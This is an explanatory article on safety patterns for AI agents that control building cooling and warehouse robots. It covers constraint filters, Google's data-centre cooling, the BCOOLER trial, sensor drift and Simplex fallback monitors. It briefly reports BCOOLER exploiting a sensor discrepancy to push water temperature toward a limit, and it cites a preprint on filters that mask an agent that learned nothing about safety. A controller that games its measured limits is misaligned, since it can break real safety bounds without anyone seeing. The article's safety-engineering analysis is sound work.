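# AI Agents That Control Buildings and Warehouses: Safety Patterns and Failure Cases

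## Where an AI agent sits in the control of a building or warehouse

Large buildings and warehouses have run on automatic control for decades. Thermostats regulate room temperature, pump controllers regulate pipe pressure, and conveyors move goods. AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions towards a goal and issue them through software, are a recent addition. An agent usually sends a number or a task to other software, which passes it down to the equipment. It seldom drives a motor or a valve itself, so much of the safety of the arrangement depends on which commands the software and equipment will accept.

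In a building, the layer beneath the agent is normally the building management system, the software and controllers that run the heating, cooling and ventilation, and often the lighting and doors. In the United States, 60% of commercial buildings over about 4,600 square metres have one, compared with 13% of smaller ones, according to *AI-Optimized Building Controls*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. AI control is therefore mostly limited to large sites for now. Honeywell's Forge Cognition, a platform of AI agents for running facilities, is in trials at sites including a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and a university in Tennessee, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026).

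Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) includes building automation and door-access systems in this category, along with factory and transport control.

### A cooling plant, from sensor to valve

All such systems are built from control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a setpoint (the target value it tries to hold), and an actuator such as a valve, switch or motor reduces the difference. Loops can be nested, so that one calculates the setpoint for another. According to NIST, cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

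In a chilled-water plant, for example, chillers cool water, pumps push it around the building, and fans blow room air across coils that hold the cold water. The water comes back warmer, and cooling towers outside release the heat. In most plants, a rule-based program called the sequence of operations decides how cold the water should be and which chillers should run. The building's weather, tenants and equipment change after an engineer writes the rules, and it is hard to write rules that stay efficient in all conditions.

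*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI agent used in place of the building management system's own rules at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 values, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine was on, and sent back 12 setpoints and commands to switch equipment on or off. The building management system could switch between its own rules and the agent's recommendations.

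One command in a plant of this sort travels as follows (the temperatures are only illustrative):

1. The agent reads the latest sensor values and sends the building management system a new setpoint for the chilled water, 6 °C in place of 7 °C.
2. The building management system compares the request with its own limits. Six degrees lies inside the permitted range, so the request goes through. Had the agent sent 2 °C, the system could have rejected the number or put the lowest permitted one in its place.
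3. The chiller's local controller takes 6 °C as its target and runs the compressor harder until the water leaving the chiller reaches it.
4. Colder water arrives at the coils. Each coil has a local controller that holds an air temperature and has no link to the agent. It closes its water valve a little, because less water now does the same work.
5. Sensors in the pipes and ducts report the new temperatures, and the agent reads them at its next five-minute step.

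The agent never sent a command to the valve. The chiller may not have received the number the agent sent, because in the system Luo and colleagues describe, the building management system can change a command before passing it on. Anyone investigating a fault in such a plant needs records of both what the agent requested and what reached the equipment.

Speed is another reason the agent sits at the top of this chain. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) notes that control loops in a building run from seconds, for fast dampers in air ducts, to several minutes, for switching chillers on and off in order. (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) A language model is an AI model that has learned from text and can read instructions, write answers and call software tools. In one chiller study covered by the review,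 a language model reportedly took about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough to choose which chiller to run but too slow for the fastest loops.

The same system can control doors. A badge reader sends a credential to a door controller, an access server approves or refuses it, and a control panel releases the lock. An agent with broad rights over a building management system may therefore also have rights over the locks, unless someone has kept them separate.

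### A robotic warehouse, from order to wheel

In a warehouse, the supervisory role belongs to the fleet manager, the software that assigns tasks and routes to the robots. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, represents the warehouse floor as a map of points joined by one-way links. A central coordinator issues tasks, such as collecting a shelf unit at one point and setting it down at another. Each robot's possible moves are to drive forward some number of points, turn, load or unload, or wait.

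*Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) shows most clearly how the work is divided between the fleet manager and the robot. It defines a message format from VDA, the German car industry's association, that lets robots of different makes work under one fleet manager. The fleet manager assigns orders, calculates routes, clears blockages, schedules charging, and communicates with doors, gates and lifts. It can also free an area for traffic or change the speed limit there. The robot works out where it is, follows its route, carries out actions such as lifting, and keeps reporting its status.

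When an order needs an item from a distant shelf, the fleet manager picks a robot and sends it a route as a list of points and links. At first, it releases only the first stretch for driving. The robot reports its progress as it drives, and the fleet manager releases more of the route as the way clears. The robot's onboard controllers turn the motors, and its sensors check its position.

When the radio link fails, a robot using the VDA format keeps its order and carries on to the last released point. The format also sends orders and instructions for immediate action as best-effort messages, which the network may lose. A fleet manager that works this way therefore cannot be relied on to halt a robot in front of a person. The robot has to do that with its own sensors and brakes. VDA states that its document is not a safety standard, and *What is the VDA 5050?*, from the institute at KIT that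 develops the format, adds that the robots themselves must comply with local safety standards.

### Four kinds of AI, by what they decide

A learned optimiser uses records of the plant's past behaviour to choose the setpoints that it predicts will use the least energy, as Luo and colleagues' agent did. Its outputs come from a fixed list, so an engineer can specify a limit for each one beforehand.

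A language-model agent chooses which tools to use and what inputs to give them. Given a complaint that a meeting room is stuffy, it might look up which ventilation unit serves the room, read the manual and call a function that raises the airflow. In one office trial that Neubauer and colleagues discuss, a model issued temperature setpoints based on heat maps, sensor data and comments from the occupants. Such an agent can do anything its tools allow, and its inputs include ordinary text, some of it from strangers.

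The fleet manager decides where and when each robot goes. Much of this software contains no learned model and relies on search methods that engineers designed. Amazon is trying to add learning. Its paper *DeepFleet* trained four models on records of robot movement and tested how well they forecast the next 60 seconds on seven warehouse floors that were not in the training data. The model that predicted position best was off by 8.7 metres on average, after adjusting for differences in timing, and its estimate of the share of time that robots lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. Amazon names adaptive routing as an intended use, but the paper reports no trial of it.

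A robot's perception system classifies what is in front of it, such as a person, a shelf or a shadow on the floor, and the robot slows down or continues depending on the result. Fortune (2024) described Amazon robots that work without fences because they have learned when to slow down around workers and visitors. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises that its Proteus robot works alongside staff who wear no special vest. Fortune's account followed a tour of the site and AWS's is marketing, so neither is evidence of how often the robots fail to detect a person.

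These kinds of agent tend to fail in different ways. An optimiser may choose a combination of settings that nobody has tried in that weather, while a language model may call the wrong tool or misread a manual. A poor routing decision usually causes a traffic jam, but a perception error can injure someone and leaves the least time for anyone to step in.

### Who decides: four levels of responsibility

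AI systems of the same kind can have different amounts of authority over equipment. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating and cooling and sorted them into four levels, based on what stands between the model's output and the equipment. These levels also apply fairly easily to warehouses. Project Eluna is a real warehouse example of the lowest level. Amazon describes it as a system that predicts bottlenecks from a building's live and past data and recommends actions to the operators. The other warehouse entries in the table are hypothetical.

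| Level | In a building | In a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The model advises and a human decides | A model suggests a slow adjustment to the cooling plant, and the operator makes it or declines | Project Eluna recommends a response to a bottleneck, and a manager acts |
| The model produces something that a human reviews | A model writes code for a new control sequence, and an engineer reads it before loading it | A model drafts new one-way rules for the aisles, and an engineer checks them before use |
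| The model acts alone at low risk | A model moves an office comfort setpoint by one degree | A model sends idle robots to charge in an area closed to people |
| The model acts alone at high risk | A model shuts down a boiler in an emergency | A model reopens an aisle to robots after people have been working in it |

The review places four of its 66 studies at the third level and none at the fourth. None of the four was a trial in a live building.

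The line between the third and fourth levels is hard to draw. Neubauer and colleagues give the sequencing of equipment without human oversight as an example of high risk. The optimiser of Luo and colleagues switched cooling equipment on and off, but it sat above a building management system with its own safety checks, which makes this much less alarming than it sounds. A one-degree difference matters little in an office but may be serious in a vaccine store. A level therefore applies to a particular command at a particular site, not to a whole product. Forge Cognition, for example, has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and operators can override it at any time, according to Climate Control News, which was relaying the vendor's account. A single mode for a whole building would cover both commands that hardly matter and commands that could hurt someone.

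### How physical control differs from office software

The effects of a command are delayed. A wrong chilled-water setpoint at two o'clock may look harmless until three, when the rooms have warmed and the plant needs time to catch up. Luo and colleagues had to predict energy use and the plant's operating limits over different time spans, because an action affects them at different speeds. An agent that judges its last command too early may correct an error that was already disappearing.

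Repeated commands also wear out machines, so retrying a failed command can do more harm than it would in office software. A compressor that starts a hundred times in an hour may not survive it. NIST notes that rebooting may be unacceptable in operational technology, and that its components last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. A new AI agent may well be sending commands to a controller that is older than the technique behind the agent.

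Some effects can't be undone, such as a coil freezing and bursting. Switching everything off doesn't always help either. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition equipment should be put in when control is lost, and the safe state for a fan that clears fumes from a laboratory is "on".

A building's shoppers, residents or patients cannot close the AI agent that controls it, as they could a writing assistant they disliked. Those in Luo and colleagues' second building breathed air from the plant whichever controller was running it. Warehouse staff may have a little more say, but they do not choose the software that steers the robots around them.

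### Protection that does not depend on the AI

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that protective functions work when needed, within a stated failure rate. For a simple switch with a long test history, engineers can estimate how often it will fail to cut out in a thousand attempts. This is much harder to estimate for a large learned model, so engineers prefer to keep protection outside the AI.

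NIST describes safety systems in chemical plants and refineries that have their own sensors, logic and shut-off devices, and that bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. These systems are often independent of ordinary control, so that a fault in one does not disable the other. Buildings and warehouses have simpler protections. A safety interlock is a device or circuit that stops equipment in a dangerous condition regardless of the supervising software's commands. One example is a pressure switch that cuts off a boiler's burner. A fallback controller is a simpler, tested controller that takes over when the AI agent fails, disconnects or breaks a limit.

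Several safeguards protect less than they appear to if one fault can defeat them all, which is called common-cause failure. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 occasions and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But if both use the same temperature sensor, and a bad sensor causes half of each one's failures, they fail together at least once in 200 occasions, which is at least fifty times as often. In the cooling plant, a sensor that reads three degrees too warm would give the agent, the limit check in the building management system and the chiller's controller the same wrong reading, but a frost switch with its own sensing element would still work.

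### Sorting failures by cause

Accounts of "AI failures" in buildings and warehouses often run together events that have little in common. Three groups keep them apart.

In the first group of cases, an AI agent caused damage or injury by choosing a setpoint, route or door command that the equipment then carried out. In the second group, conventional automation caused the harm. Examples include a fixed timetable that stops a fan and a robot that follows hand-written rules into a rack, even if the vendor calls the product intelligent. This group also includes cases where an intruder breaks into a building management system and changes its settings by hand. The third group covers what researchers or vendors have shown only in a test, whether in simulation, in a laboratory or in a staged attack on a real system with its owner's consent.

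The public record has few cases of the first kind in buildings and many of the other two. The other two kinds are still useful, because a jammed valve does the same damage whoever commanded it, and a test can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But conventional accidents don't show how often AI agents choose badly, and a successful laboratory attack shows only that such an attack is possible. A case belongs in the first group only if there is evidence that the agent issued the command and that the command reached the equipment unaltered, not just that AI was present somewhere on the site.

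## Checking each command before it reaches the equipment

A constraint filter removes or alters any proposed command that breaks a stated limit. For example, a building management system might reject a chilled-water setpoint of 2 °C. Engineers can write and test such a filter without knowing how the agent makes its choices, so it is well suited to safeguarding a learned model.

Another approach is to penalise the agent during training whenever it breaks a limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as simple but often ineffective for the hard physical limits of electricity grids. Luo and colleagues, who worked on cooling plants, found it very hard to get anyone to give them specific penalty values. A facility manager would have to decide, for example, how many kilowatt-hours of savings justify exceeding a clinic's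 temperature limit by one degree. Filtering may also work better than penalties. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, cites research in which an agent first learned to imitate another controller and a filter then corrected its actions. This agent broke temperature limits far less often than agents trained with penalties.

### Google's data centres, 2018

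In 2016, Google used an AI system to recommend cooling settings to its data-centre operators. They found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and by 2018 Google was letting a new system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. Software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change energy use and temperature. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety limits. It sends the instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

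Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The agent estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence.
- Two layers of software verify each action, one in the cloud and one on site.
- Software continuously monitors whether the AI is breaking a safety limit.
- If the AI does break one, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
- The handover is smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the plant.
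- The cloud software and the site stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules serve as a backup whenever AI control ends.
- A human can override the AI at any time.

Only two safeguards, the confidence estimate and the two-layer verification, screen every command before it reaches the equipment. Most of the others apply after something has gone wrong. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), a data-centre manager can also watch the system work and see how confident the algorithm is.

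Repeating the check on site is useful because the cloud and the site can have different limits. If an operator takes a pump out of service and updates the limits on site, but nobody updates the list in the cloud, the agent will keep trying to use the pump and the local system will keep blocking the commands. The local check can also stop a faulty command that got through the cloud check because of a software bug. It helps much less with a faulty sensor if both checks rely on that sensor, and Gamble and Gao do not explain how independent the two checks are.

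Google also restricted the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety and reliability. The narrow range probably helps the predictions too, because the plant stays close to conditions the neural networks have data on. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Google reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Google measured the improvement against the plant's performance before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of it. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the filter rejected a command or how often the plant broke a limit.

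### How BCOOLER got from 100,000 candidates to one command

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, ran an agent called BCOOLER at a university campus and a mixed-use building. It developed from the algorithm used in Google's data centres, but its task was harder because it controlled several chillers at once and because demand for cooling in a commercial building rises and falls with the number of people inside, whereas demand in a Google data centre is fairly steady.

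At each five-minute step, BCOOLER had about a minute to turn its 50 measurements into values for 12 control variables. It did this in four stages:

1. It generated candidate commands, each a complete set of values for the 12 variables, and kept only those that satisfied 59 limits on actions. Even with just four values for each continuous variable there would be about 10 million combinations. The limits cut this to about 100,000.
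2. For every candidate, ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use and the 24 future measurements that had limits. For an upper limit, the prediction was the highest reading over the next 15 minutes, and for a lower limit it was the lowest.
3. It discarded any candidate whose predicted measurements broke a limit or came too close to one.
4. From the remainder, it usually chose the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it picked at random instead, favouring promising candidates that the networks disagreed about, in order to gather new data.

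The random choices sound risky in an occupied building, but they came only from candidates that had already passed the filter.

For an upper limit, the rule in the third stage keeps a candidate if

μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten networks' predictions, σ is their standard deviation (how far they disagree), u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the filter is. The ten networks had the same design but different random starting weights, and each received the training data in a different order. They tend to agree in familiar conditions and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so a candidate has to stay further from the limit when the agent has less experience of it.

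Suppose the supply water must not exceed 46°F (7.8°C). One candidate has a predicted peak of 45.2°F and an uncertainty of 0.5°F. With α = 2, the sum is 45.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 46.2°F. This is above the limit, so the filter rejects the candidate even though its predicted peak is acceptable. The table compares it with two other invented candidates.

| Predicted peak (°F) | Uncertainty (°F) | Sum with α = 1 | Sum with α = 2 |
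|---|---|---|---|
| 45.2 | 0.5 | 45.7, kept | 46.2, rejected |
| 45.6 | 0.1 | 45.7, kept | 45.8, kept |
| 45.9 | 0.3 | 46.2, rejected | 46.5, rejected |

The second candidate has a higher predicted temperature than the first, but it passes the check at both settings because the networks' predictions for it are close together. In the live trials α was 1, so BCOOLER would have kept the first candidate too.

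If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a candidate that barely passed with α = 1 would have about a 16% chance of breaking the limit. With α = 2 the chance would be about 2%, but the filter would reject more energy-saving commands. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because σ measures disagreement between the networks, and networks trained on the same faulty records can agree closely and all be wrong.

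### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

The 59 limits on actions apply to numbers that the agent itself sends. At one site, for example, each chiller's temperature setpoint had to be between 40 and 52°F (4.4 and 11.1 °C). Software can check each number against its allowed range before sending it, so it can guarantee that no command breaks such a limit, provided the software works.

The 24 limits on measurements apply to how the plant behaves after a command, which also depends on the weather, the occupants and the condition of the machines. Luo and colleagues considered these limits impossible to guarantee. They designed BCOOLER to meet them when its predictions were correct, and allowed a small amount of violation. Su and colleagues draw the same distinction for electricity grids, where restricting the agent's choices is straightforward but keeping the resulting voltages and flows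 within safe bounds is the main difficulty.

Limiting a controller's commands does not guarantee a safe outcome. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial of two controllers in occupied housing, in which a fixed layer of software prevented any thermostat setpoint below 17 °C. The paper credits this layer with ensuring that the house never became dangerously cold, whatever the controller's output. That claim is slightly too strong, because the layer only kept the setpoint from going below 17 °C. If the heating had broken down on a winter night, the house would still have gone cold.

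Some limits restrict how fast a command can change. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for hotel air-conditioning that sets how far each chilled-water valve opens. A fixed rule lets the valve move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute step. If the valve is 40% open and the agent requests 95%, the rule sends 50%. BCOOLER's filter would have discarded the command instead of altering it. No part of the rule is learned, so more training cannot loosen it. However, the valve needs at least half an hour to reach 95%, even if that is the right setting.

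Luo and colleagues took BCOOLER's longest-lasting decision, whether to switch chillers on or off, away from the learned model and gave it to hand-written rules based on engineering knowledge and past data. The chillers could switch on and off no more than once every two hours, so before shutting one down, the agent had to predict whether the others could cope for the next two hours. Its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. After the rules made this decision, the model chose the remaining settings.

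### The live trial

Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER with the conventional controller, Trane's sequence of operations, for three months at each site. The two controllers ran on alternate days, so each had a similar mix of weather and weekdays. They left out the first two hours after each switch, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand, and averaged the differences, weighting each set of conditions by how much time the plant spent in it.

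BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. The project had already tuned the conventional controller, so the savings over an ordinary plant may be larger. BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low demand, when the plant had spare capacity and more control options. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they provide less evidence about long periods of extreme heat, when a plant has the least room to correct a mistake.

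There is less evidence on safety. For one of the two sites, Luo and colleagues chart how often each controller kept measurements within each limit. They describe the two rates as comparable but give no overall percentage or statistical test. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The team worked with Trane to correct these limits, so a violation early in the trial may not mean the same as one later. The results suggest that BCOOLER was not much worse than the conventional controller at keeping within limits, but they don't show that it was safer.

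The trial also cannot show how much the filter contributed. Luo and colleagues never ran BCOOLER with the filter or any other precaution removed, because the trials were too short and conditions too variable for such a comparison.

### Missing limits and limits that conflict

Luo and colleagues are unusually open about what went wrong in their trials on live buildings. They report no resulting damage or injury, so the problems below are test findings rather than cases of harm by an AI agent.

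A filter can only enforce limits that someone has written down. Facility managers could easily recognise a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone in mathematical form. Some limits were complicated, such as an upper limit on a temperature that was a formula with six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the facility manager. Some limits also used different units from the sensors. An upper limit of 45, intended as Fahrenheit, would never take effect on a sensor that reads the water at 7 °C.

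The opposite problem occurs when the limits together permit no command. Suppose the chilled-water setpoint is 47°F, one limit allows it to move by at most 2°F per step, and a manager adds another that requires 44°F or less. Each limit is reasonable, but no setpoint satisfies both, because the agent can go no lower than 45°F in one step. BCOOLER sometimes ran out of candidates this way and handed control back to the conventional controller. The team then had to work out which limits conflicted and fix them with Trane.

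The team also found excessive limits by comparing the two controllers' decisions. The conventional controller had sometimes taken actions that BCOOLER would have chosen but was not allowed to take, so the team relaxed those limits. This was probably sensible, as the plant had already run that way. A limit that blocks savings may be a mistake, but it may also protect against a danger that the conventional controller avoids by some other rule. Only someone who knows the plant can tell which, and Luo and colleagues describe the process as slow and easy to get wrong.

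### Drifting sensors

Sensors lose accuracy with age, often so slowly that nobody notices this "sensor drift". Luo and colleagues found it by comparing two temperature sensors, one at a chiller and one in the common supply pipe. When only that chiller is running, the water leaving it flows straight into the pipe, so the two sensors should read about the same. Over time their readings diverged, and when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors, the readings jumped.

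BCOOLER learned to exploit one such discrepancy. The supply water had an upper limit of 45°F, measured in the common pipe, and the agent aimed as close to it as possible because warmer water takes less energy to produce. The chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe, so a chiller setpoint of 45°F gave only 43°F in the pipe. BCOOLER therefore requested 47°F to bring the water in the pipe to 45°F.

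Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the sensor in the pipe was correct. But when two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. If the sensor in the pipe had been reading 2°F too low, the water would really have been at 47°F, above the limit, and the filter would have passed every command. A third sensor could help identify the faulty one, though *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that checking a sensor against its neighbours requires the building to have redundant sensors.

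Control loops can also hide the fault. Suppose a room sensor reads one degree too low. The heating warms the room to 22 °C, while the display shows the target of 21 °C. The only sign may be a heating valve that is open slightly more than usual. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites research on this masking effect, but adds that a faulty measurement does not always matter to a particular controller. For example, an extra degree would hardly be noticeable in an office corridor.

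Slow sensor drift is hard to detect even with software designed to find faults. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) tested a standard statistical method on two days of building data, with a simulated drift of 2.5 °C added to one sensor's readings. The method flagged 111 of the 1,032 faulty samples, or about 11%. The error was at first too small to detect, and the paper concludes that detecting drift always involves some delay.

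Sudden sensor errors are easier to handle than gradual drift. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues includes a forecaster that learns from every new reading, including bad ones. Five software gates limit the damage by handling missing values, values outside a physical range, numbers that the computer cannot process, learning steps that are too large, and faults in saving or loading the model. In a replay of past data with three false jumps of 3 to 5 °C, the forecaster settled again within nine five-minute steps. A drifting sensor could pass all five gates because each reading is plausible and close to the one before, and the forecaster would gradually learn to treat the wrong temperature as normal.

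### When the prediction model is wrong

BCOOLER's filter depended on its predictions, but early versions had a serious flaw because the neural network ignored the commands and used only the state of the plant. It could still predict the historical data well because the conventional controller that produced the data follows fixed rules and often sent the same values for the whole period.

The filter is useless if the model predicts the same result whichever command the agent considers, because all the candidates then pass or all of them fail. The ordinary measure of prediction error did not reveal this problem. The team found it by changing one command at a time and checking whether the prediction responded as an engineer would expect. They made this check one of their tests before deployment. To fix the problem, they removed most of the less relevant measurements from the model's inputs and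 trained only on data from BCOOLER's own decisions, even though they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller.

A good model can also go out of date. Scale and dirt build up in a chiller over months and reduce its capacity, and a cleaning restores it immediately. Engineers also made several changes during the trials to the software that passed BCOOLER's commands to the equipment. BCOOLER retrained every day on all the data so far, but one day added only about 300 examples, so a sudden change could take a while to show up in its predictions. *Q-DASC* (2026), a preprint on experimental quantum controllers for heating and cooling, says that a predictive filter is only as good as its model, and that building models tend to be wrong in particular conditions even when they are accurate overall.

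Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem, mostly in simulation. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) proposes a filter that needs no model of the building and corrects the agent's actions based on the current room temperature and electricity price. Such a filter avoids prediction errors because it makes no predictions, but it may act late in a building that takes hours to warm up.

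*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) tries to prove that a trained controller is safe before anyone uses it. The method estimates how much, at most, a given change in conditions can alter the building's temperature and the controller's output. If both effects are small enough, and disturbances such as the weather stay within an assumed size, the temperature cannot leave a safe band. In simulation, the method certified a margin of about 2 °C. But as with BCOOLER's predictions, the estimate for the building comes from recorded data, so an unusual day missing from the records could invalidate the proof.

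### Newer deployments, 2025 and 2026

Learned cooling control has had other large trials since Google's system and BCOOLER. *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025), an analysis for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, lists Google, Meta and Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre among its users, with Microsoft running pilots. Meta trains its agent in a simulator, and its paper *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports lower energy and water use in the company's data centres.

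The strongest recent field result comes from *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The agent learned from existing records of the plant, without experimenting on it first. In 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, Zhan and colleagues measured cooling savings of 14–21% and reported no violation of any safety or operating limit. This looks better than BCOOLER's record, but the two are hard to compare because the buildings and limits were different.

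Equinix, a data-centre company, runs a filter that resembles Google's. Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, describes an "AI gateway" between the learned model and the local control systems. The gateway translates each recommendation into a format the local systems can use and blocks any that would take the site outside safe operating conditions. It also reports each rejection to the model, which learns to avoid similar recommendations. Equinix claims to save 900 megawatt-hours a year at a site in Frankfurt. The company also spent $36 million replacing equipment at 79 sites, and Benitez does not say whether Frankfurt was one of them, so the saving may not be entirely due to the AI.

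In a press release, the vendor FLUIX AI (2026) said its product had taken direct control of cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, within limits set by the operators. The company reported no breach of the site's service commitments over several months. The energy saving given in the release is a modelled figure.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that tests candidate controllers in a digital twin, a simulation of the data centre continually updated with live sensor data, before one takes charge of the real plant. Experts also review the choice. On a real cooling system, the platform saved up to 4.09% of energy compared with conventional control, without breaking service commitments. Simulated tests can reveal problems that build up over many steps, which a check on a single command would miss. However, a drifting sensor would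 corrupt the twin and everything else that uses that sensor's readings.

The hotel controller that Ali and colleagues describe is at an earlier stage. It has been running on 104 units in shadow mode, which means the system records its commands but never carries them out. Ali and colleagues say they have not yet shown any effect on comfort or energy use in a real building.

The savings from these projects are a poor guide to what another site would save. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures are not always comparable and may tell operators little about their own facilities. Google's 2016 claim of up to 40% lower cooling energy is still the best-known benchmark, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised it for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Operators also seem to have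 become more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues cite surveys in which the share who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

Reports of zero violations also need careful reading when a filter is in place. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), another preprint on quantum controllers, argues that a filter can hide an agent that has learned nothing about safety. If one agent proposes an unsafe command once in 1,000 steps and another does so 300 times, both will record zero violations behind a perfect filter. If the filter then fails for an hour, or 12 five-minute steps, the second agent will send three or four unsafe commands on average, while the first will almost certainly send none. The preprint recommends counting violations before and after filtering, and testing the agent with the filter off. In a real plant, the count before filtering is easy to keep because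 the filter already identifies every command it rejects, but tests without the filter are better run in a simulator.

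## Safety cut-outs and fallback controllers for heating and cooling

A command check protects a building only while the check is running and its sensors are accurate. If a software update disables the check, or the agent stops sending commands, most buildings keep the plant within its limits with simple devices on the equipment and a conventional controller that can take over.

### Protecting an air-handling unit from frost

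An air-handling unit draws in outdoor air, warms or cools it, and blows it into the ducts. Suppose it is −5 °C outside and a faulty command from an agent fully opens the outdoor-air damper while the heating valve is shut. Water standing in the heating coil could freeze and burst the coil. Several safeguards can prevent this (the settings below are illustrative).

A limit on the rate of change, like the one on the hotel's chilled-water valves, slows the damper and gives other devices time to react. Protective commands should bypass the limit, because it would delay them too.

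A watchdog timer detects when an agent has stopped sending messages. Each message restarts the timer's countdown, and if the countdown reaches zero, the timer starts a handover to another controller. For an agent that sends commands every five minutes, a setting of 11 minutes allows for one lost message but not two in a row. A poorly designed watchdog can miss a crash, because the program that handles communication may keep resending the last command after the program that makes decisions has stopped. One remedy is to include the time of the latest sensor readings in each message and have the watchdog restart its countdown only if those readings are recent. A watchdog doesn't protect against bad commands that arrive on time.

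The fallback controller is usually the building's ordinary rule-based program, as it was for Google's data centres and for BCOOLER. It needs a trigger based on the state of the plant, such as supply air colder than 8 °C, as well as the watchdog's signal. It also has to work when needed, which is less certain if it has sat idle for two years. In BCOOLER's trial, the conventional controller ran on alternate days, so any fault in it would soon have shown.

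The safety interlock here is a frost thermostat, which has a sensing tube strung across the coil and a switch in the fan's control circuit. When part of the tube cools to about 3 °C, the switch stops the fan and a spring closes the damper. The thermostat needs no network or software, but it is crude, because stopping the fan cuts off the fresh air and someone often has to reset the switch by hand. Engineers therefore set the fallback controller to act at a higher temperature than the interlock.

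### The Simplex arrangement

A fallback controller is of little use if it takes over too late. The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, sets in advance when the fallback takes over. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while a system was running.

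Simplex has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe (here, the AI agent), a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller does not have to do everything the agent can do. The trusted controller may use more energy, for instance, as long as it keeps the plant safe. A Simplex monitor takes control away from the agent, whereas a constraint filter corrects or rejects single commands and can leave the agent in charge indefinitely.

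The monitor needs a definition of the recoverable region, which is the set of conditions from which the trusted controller can bring the plant back without breaking a limit. This region is smaller than the region inside the limits. For example, suppose a server room must stay below 32 °C and its backup cooling takes 15 minutes to start. If the room is at 31 °C and warming quickly, it is still within the limit, but the backup cooling will start too late to keep it there.

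The switching condition can be written as follows. The agent stays in control only while

Reach(x, u, Δ) ⊆ R

where x is the present state of the plant, u is the agent's command, Δ is the time until the next check, and R is the recoverable region. Reach(x, u, Δ) is the set of all states the plant could get to in that time, allowing for disturbances such as a rise in heat load. If even one of those states lies outside R, the monitor hands over immediately.

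Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that the timing of the handover depends on how accurately engineers can calculate R. If the calculated region is too large, the handover may come too late. If it is too small, the monitor takes over when there is no danger, and the savings expected from the agent are lost. They propose calculating many regions in advance, for different operating conditions, and having the monitor pick the one that fits current conditions. The monitor can also choose among several trusted controllers. In a building, it might hand over control later on a cool night than on a hot afternoon.

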